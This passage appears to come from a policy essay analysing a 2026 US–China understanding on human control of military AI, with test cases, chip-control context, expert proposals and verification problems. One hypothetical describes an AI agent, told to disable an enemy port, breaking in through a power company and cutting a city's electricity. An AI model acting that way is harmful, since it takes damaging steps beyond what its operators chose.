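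A president can tighten a military's rules by issuing an order, without a treaty. Neither government has published such an order since the Shenzhen meeting, so there is no evidence yet that either military is under tighter rules than before.

### Three test cases

The differences between Bessent's versions matter most when a person and a machine share the work.

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No major operation launched without a human |
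|---|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm picks its own targets after a commander approves the mission | Broken, unless approving the mission counts as involvement in every strike | Broken if the raid is "major" | Kept |
| An AI warning system advises a nuclear commander | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| An AI agent carries out a cyberattack | Broken if the agent chooses targets alone | Unclear whether a cyberattack counts | Kept if a person ordered the attack |

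Suppose a commander sends two hundred drones to destroy the air-defence radars along a stretch of coast within two hours. The drones find the radars, divide them up and attack, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The American directive treats these drones as autonomous weapons but could allow them, because the commander arguably exercised judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Under China's definition, they would be allowed as long as the commander could recall them. If the enemy jammed the radio link, nobody could recall them, but they would still lack other features that the definition lists.

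How much control the commander has depends on the limits set beforehand. A two-hour search for radars on an empty coast leaves far less to the software than a week-long hunt for vehicles in a city, though a human is "involved" in both. An agreement meant to restrain swarms would have to address those limits, and Bessent did not mention any.

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports that a dozen missiles are probably on their way, and recommends a launch before they land. Because a human commander makes the decision, the arrangement satisfies the Lima statement and every version of the Shenzhen understanding, even if the warning is false.

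In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. A requirement for human involvement does not guarantee that the person involved will have an independent reason to doubt the machine, as Petrov did. The older American wording, which China objected to in Seoul, comes closer to addressing this problem because it keeps a human in the loop for actions that "inform" a nuclear decision.

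Suppose a military unit tells an AI agent to shut down the computers that run an enemy port and lets it choose the method. The agent gets in through a neighbouring power company and cuts electricity to a city in the process. Nobody chose to attack the power company, although a person ordered the attack on the port.

It is unclear whether the understanding applies to cyber operations, because governments run many of them in secret, often through intelligence agencies, and may not regard them as military actions. Existing policies do not help, since Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber capabilities and China's definition covers only lethal weapons. An agreed rule could therefore add more in this case than in the other two, especially if it required a person to approve each new network that an agent enters. Bessent mentioned cyberattacks on CNBC, but only to argue that American companies must stay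 ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models already used to carry them out.

### The chip rule and the claim about competition

Bessent also told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Reuters reported that the restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Renting had let those customers use hardware they could not import.

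Reuters quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had "curtailed" this remote access. He added that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own.

Xi went ahead with the meeting and still called for closer communication on AI, which supports Bessent's claim. The narrow promise also doesn't require either side to give up computing power, and having a person approve the start of a major operation takes very little time.

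The claim is weaker for stricter rules. If one side's drones can choose a target within a second, a force that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose the fight, and each side will fear this more as the other's AI improves. Chinese commanders who expect to be short of chips may not want to give up speed as well. The Americans, who are working hard to keep their lead in AI, would have to agree not to use part of that lead.

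## Whether the talks should go further, and in what form

The Shenzhen understanding, on its narrowest reading, requires almost nothing of either military. Well before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, analysts were arguing about whether the two governments should attempt more. Most of them wrote between May and September 2026, so later events have tested some of their predictions.

### Whether military AI belongs on the agenda

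On 4 May 2026, ten days before the Beijing summit, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*. They wanted Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons, have officials work out what that means in practice, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Their main worry was accidents, such as a collision between two countries' autonomous ships or an AI cyberattack on the wrong target. If each side has explained how its systems should behave, the other has a better chance of recognising a malfunction.

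Stokes and Remler also thought military AI would be easier to discuss than other AI subjects, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war. Competition for markets between US and Chinese companies complicates talks on other AI subjects, and distrust left over from COVID-19 complicates any talks on misuse of the technology.

The two governments did roughly the opposite. In May, Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and the September texts left weapons out. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University's AI governance centre, observed that Bessent's wording moved the talks away from military rivalry and towards a threat both countries share. Officials find terrorists easier to discuss than each other's drones, and the record up to November fits the Fudan reading better than the CNAS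 one.

Chinese analysts had not expected much more. In *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (*South China Morning Post*), Wang (2026) reported that they expected communication channels on military AI risks and possibly a more detailed discussion of the 2024 nuclear understanding. The governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents but have published nothing further on nuclear decisions.

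CNAS added that Washington would gain even if the talks failed, because it would look responsible and Beijing "recalcitrant". This argument is weaker than the one about accidents, which doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. By May the United States had already voted against the UN resolution on military AI and declined to sign at A Coruña, so other governments had reason to doubt its enthusiasm.

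### What Beijing wants from the talks

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on China, published *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) as the Beijing summit ended. It complained that Xi had used the meeting to secure predictable trade and protect China's long-term investments in its own power. On AI, it called only for stronger export controls to secure the US lead. The paper did not mention the AI talks, so it is not evidence that FDD opposed them.

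In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, Chris McGuire argued that Beijing sees a safety dialogue as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, also doubted that China would keep any serious promise. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed the Soviet Union's concessions for weakening it.

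Later events count against the simplest version of this argument. In September, Greer ruled out discussing chip controls, and the latest chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, yet Beijing kept talking. A government that wanted only chips had good reason to walk out. Chips still matter to the Chinese side, though. Fudan University called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both countries' sincerity in the AI dialogue.

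Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of the United States. In an article summarised by Geopolitechs, Jin Liang of the *Beijing Daily* wrote that Washington avoids international rules on military AI because they could erode its lead.

Dragging out talks on military AI to buy time would help Beijing only if Washington held something back for the sake of the talks, and on chips this autumn it did not. After Shenzhen, Kuo Yu-jen, a China specialist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, said the year's summits had served Xi's goal of continuing to talk while "dragging things out", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). That may well be true of trade, but Chinese engineers can keep working on military AI whether or not diplomats meet.

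Sceptics also warn that limits would bind the United States more tightly than China. Stokes and Remler acknowledged Beijing's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal, but argued that the United States already had a policy on military AI, which let its diplomats speak with authority without giving up capabilities. That argument became somewhat weaker a month later, when Trump rescinded the Biden directive on AI in national security.

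Whether the objection holds depends on the limit. A promise that no machine will start a major operation alone would constrain neither side. A rule that a person must approve every strike would probably constrain the Americans more for now, because they use AI more in combat. Wang reported that US forces relied on AI more heavily against Iran than in any previous war, and that the systems they used included Maven, which analysed data and recommended operations. The press would also be more likely to report American breaches than Chinese ones.

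McGuire considered nuclear use "a class of one", the only military decision that both governments would willingly keep AI out of. That claim has held so far despite Bessent's account of Shenzhen, because on the narrow reading of his account neither army gives up any advantage it now has.

McGuire's remedy, which is to confine talks to safety and make export controls much tighter, is less convincing. McGuire thought the controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, which would supposedly make China fear American AI enough to bargain. But if Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for stronger countries to stay ahead, a larger American lead should make them more suspicious of arms control.

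McGuire's Cold War example is inconclusive. Moscow signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis and while still well behind the United States. But it accepted limits on its long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

### Exchanging methods or negotiating limits

Even McGuire accepts that the two governments should meet. The larger disagreement is over whether their officials should compare methods or bargain over limits.

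In July, the Brookings Institution published the most modest proposal, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). It called for government specialists from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. They might later agree on red lines, but only after rebuilding some trust.

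Their model was the Lima statement. Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to decide on nuclear use, so their officials had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. Such a statement can last without enforcement because both leaders already prefer the restraint it describes, but an announcement won't produce restraint that one leader thinks puts him at a disadvantage.

On the eve of the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) made a similar proposal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. He wanted the two sides to discuss how to test AI for extreme risks, much as carmakers crash-test vehicles, and rejected any trade of "chips for safety". He was more specific about secrecy, saying that officials could explain how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal how they try to extract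 sensitive data from it.

Singer was also more hopeful about China than McGuire was. He pointed out that Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder had found the results similar to his company's.

These proposals suit the models that companies release, but they hardly address weapons. Engineers might compare ways to detect corrupted data, and an air force could use those methods in its target-recognition software. But they wouldn't help a ship's captain predict whether the foreign drone boat ahead will turn away.

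Several experts want negotiated limits. In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published a joint Brookings paper, *Advancing human control of military AI*, which grew out of an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted to bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own.

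Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the governments could not use the same phrase for different amounts of autonomy. Even the experts in the unofficial dialogue use separate glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams each wrote one so that they could understand what the other meant.

Jiang (2026) had set out a longer list of proposals in May, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. The two countries would promise not to hack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems or feed it false data. They would also ban putting nuclear weapons on unmanned craft, starting with a pledge not to deploy them around Taiwan or in the South China Sea.

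The ban looks more achievable, because an unmanned submarine is at least a physical object and neither government has announced plans to arm one with nuclear weapons. The promise about nuclear command is harder to keep, partly because those networks may share equipment with civilian ones, as Jiang acknowledged. A serious promise would also require Washington to restrict its "left-of-launch" plans to disable missiles electronically before anyone fires them, which worry Chinese strategists. Spying would remain a problem, since an intruder who is only collecting intelligence can look much like one preparing sabotage.

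Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University took a middle position in the June collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He thought the two governments should deepen the principles they already share and not rush into substantive military talks, because neither will be open about its nuclear forces. He suggested persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. He also wanted officials to divide nuclear decision-making into steps and identify the risks of AI at each one.

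This may be the most useful of these ideas. Each government could state at which steps it requires a person, from detecting a launch to transmitting an order, without describing its software. The two governments would also have to discuss warning and intelligence, which the Lima statement left out.

### Who should attend

McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all blamed the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. This is partly right, but both delegations were more mixed than that, and more engineers would not have helped much while the two teams had different instructions.

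Finance officials bring access to the leaders. That matters a great deal in China, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose January article AsiaOne cited. Freeman noted that Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She wrote that no one in the Chinese system wants to respond until the top leadership has chosen a position, which can take days.

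MacCarthy and Schonander advised Washington to send senior officials and technical experts from its main agencies in the same delegation. China was rumoured at the time to be sending Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, and they wanted the US to match his rank. Singer proposed that the government also consult American AI companies, while watching for their commercial interests.

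None of these people can say what a drone swarm does when it loses its radio link, so the talks need serving officers who can. CNAS wanted the revived military contacts to work out the details of any principles. Sun preferred to begin with unofficial meetings of retired officers, who can speak more freely but can't change orders.

The case for having diplomats handle the talks is stronger on the Chinese side than on the American side. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it. A sensible arrangement would keep Bessent and He Lifeng in charge and put a military working group under them, with arms control diplomats and engineers as members.

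Freeman's warning also affects how an emergency line should work. Jiang proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government could send the last of these messages without admitting anything. If both governments approved that message in advance, a duty officer might be able to send it within minutes, without waiting for Beijing or Washington to decide what had happened.

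### What outsiders can check

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs. A weapon's autonomy is much harder to check. A software update could let a drone fire without an operator's approval and leave its appearance unchanged. Inspectors who read the drone's code would learn military secrets, and its owners could install different code after the inspection.

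McGuire concluded that no one could verify an agreement on AI safety. Chinese analysts also see verification as a difficulty. Sun listed it among the obstacles to military talks, and Jiang conceded that his own proposals fall "far short" of assurances that the other side could check.

Some evidence comes from what governments publish. Congress and reporters can compare the Pentagon's conduct with its directive on autonomous weapons. China offers declarations instead. In March, a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapons must remain under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But he was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. His answer was a criticism of Washington, and it is weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders may do than a published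 order would be.

Exercises reveal a little more. If drones keep choosing and attacking new targets after jamming has cut their radio links, no one is approving the strikes. If they circle or fly home, a person may have been approving the strikes before the link was cut. But this evidence is limited, because an army can use a different mode in war than in training.

Accidents may provide the best evidence. Jiang suggested handling incidents involving unmanned equipment somewhat like air crashes, with agreed procedures for investigation. Investigators could ask for records of what the machine detected and who approved its actions. A government could forge these records, but the other side could check them against its own radar tracks and radio recordings.

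An officer's use of judgement is the hardest thing to check, because a log can record that the officer approved forty targets in an hour but not whether they would have noticed a bad one. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) urged both governments to acknowledge automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. The governments could go further by giving officers deliberately wrong recommendations in training and comparing how often the officers catch the errors. That would expose much less than opening the software to inspection.

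Verification matters more when the parties are more tempted to cheat. No leader gains much by letting a machine start a war without orders, so a promise to prevent that can hold even with weak evidence of compliance. McGuire's objection is strongest against a rule that a person must approve every target, because commanders in a fast battle would be tempted to break it secretly.

### How long the warmer relationship may last

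Few reactions to Shenzhen dealt with the military understanding in detail. Analysts mostly discussed whether the friendlier relationship would hold. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quoted George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy. Chen thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls and suggested building trust by starting with something easy.

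Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said in the AsiaOne article that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. Holding some back gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. Shen was speaking of US–China relations in general, but if Beijing treats military AI the same way, it may delay confirming Bessent's account until it wants something in return.

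*Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reported that analysts expected new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington to test the détente. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Republicans lost ground in the November midterms, and members of both parties in Congress want tougher measures against China. The analyst Even Rogers Pay, of the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, was more positive and told CNA that even a holding pattern was significant after the elections and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive.

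Taiwan is probably the greater danger to military talks. China cancelled several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi warned Trump about Taiwan again in Shenzhen. If Beijing treated the incident channel the same way, it could be closed during a crisis over Taiwan, when a drone accident would be most likely to look like an attack.
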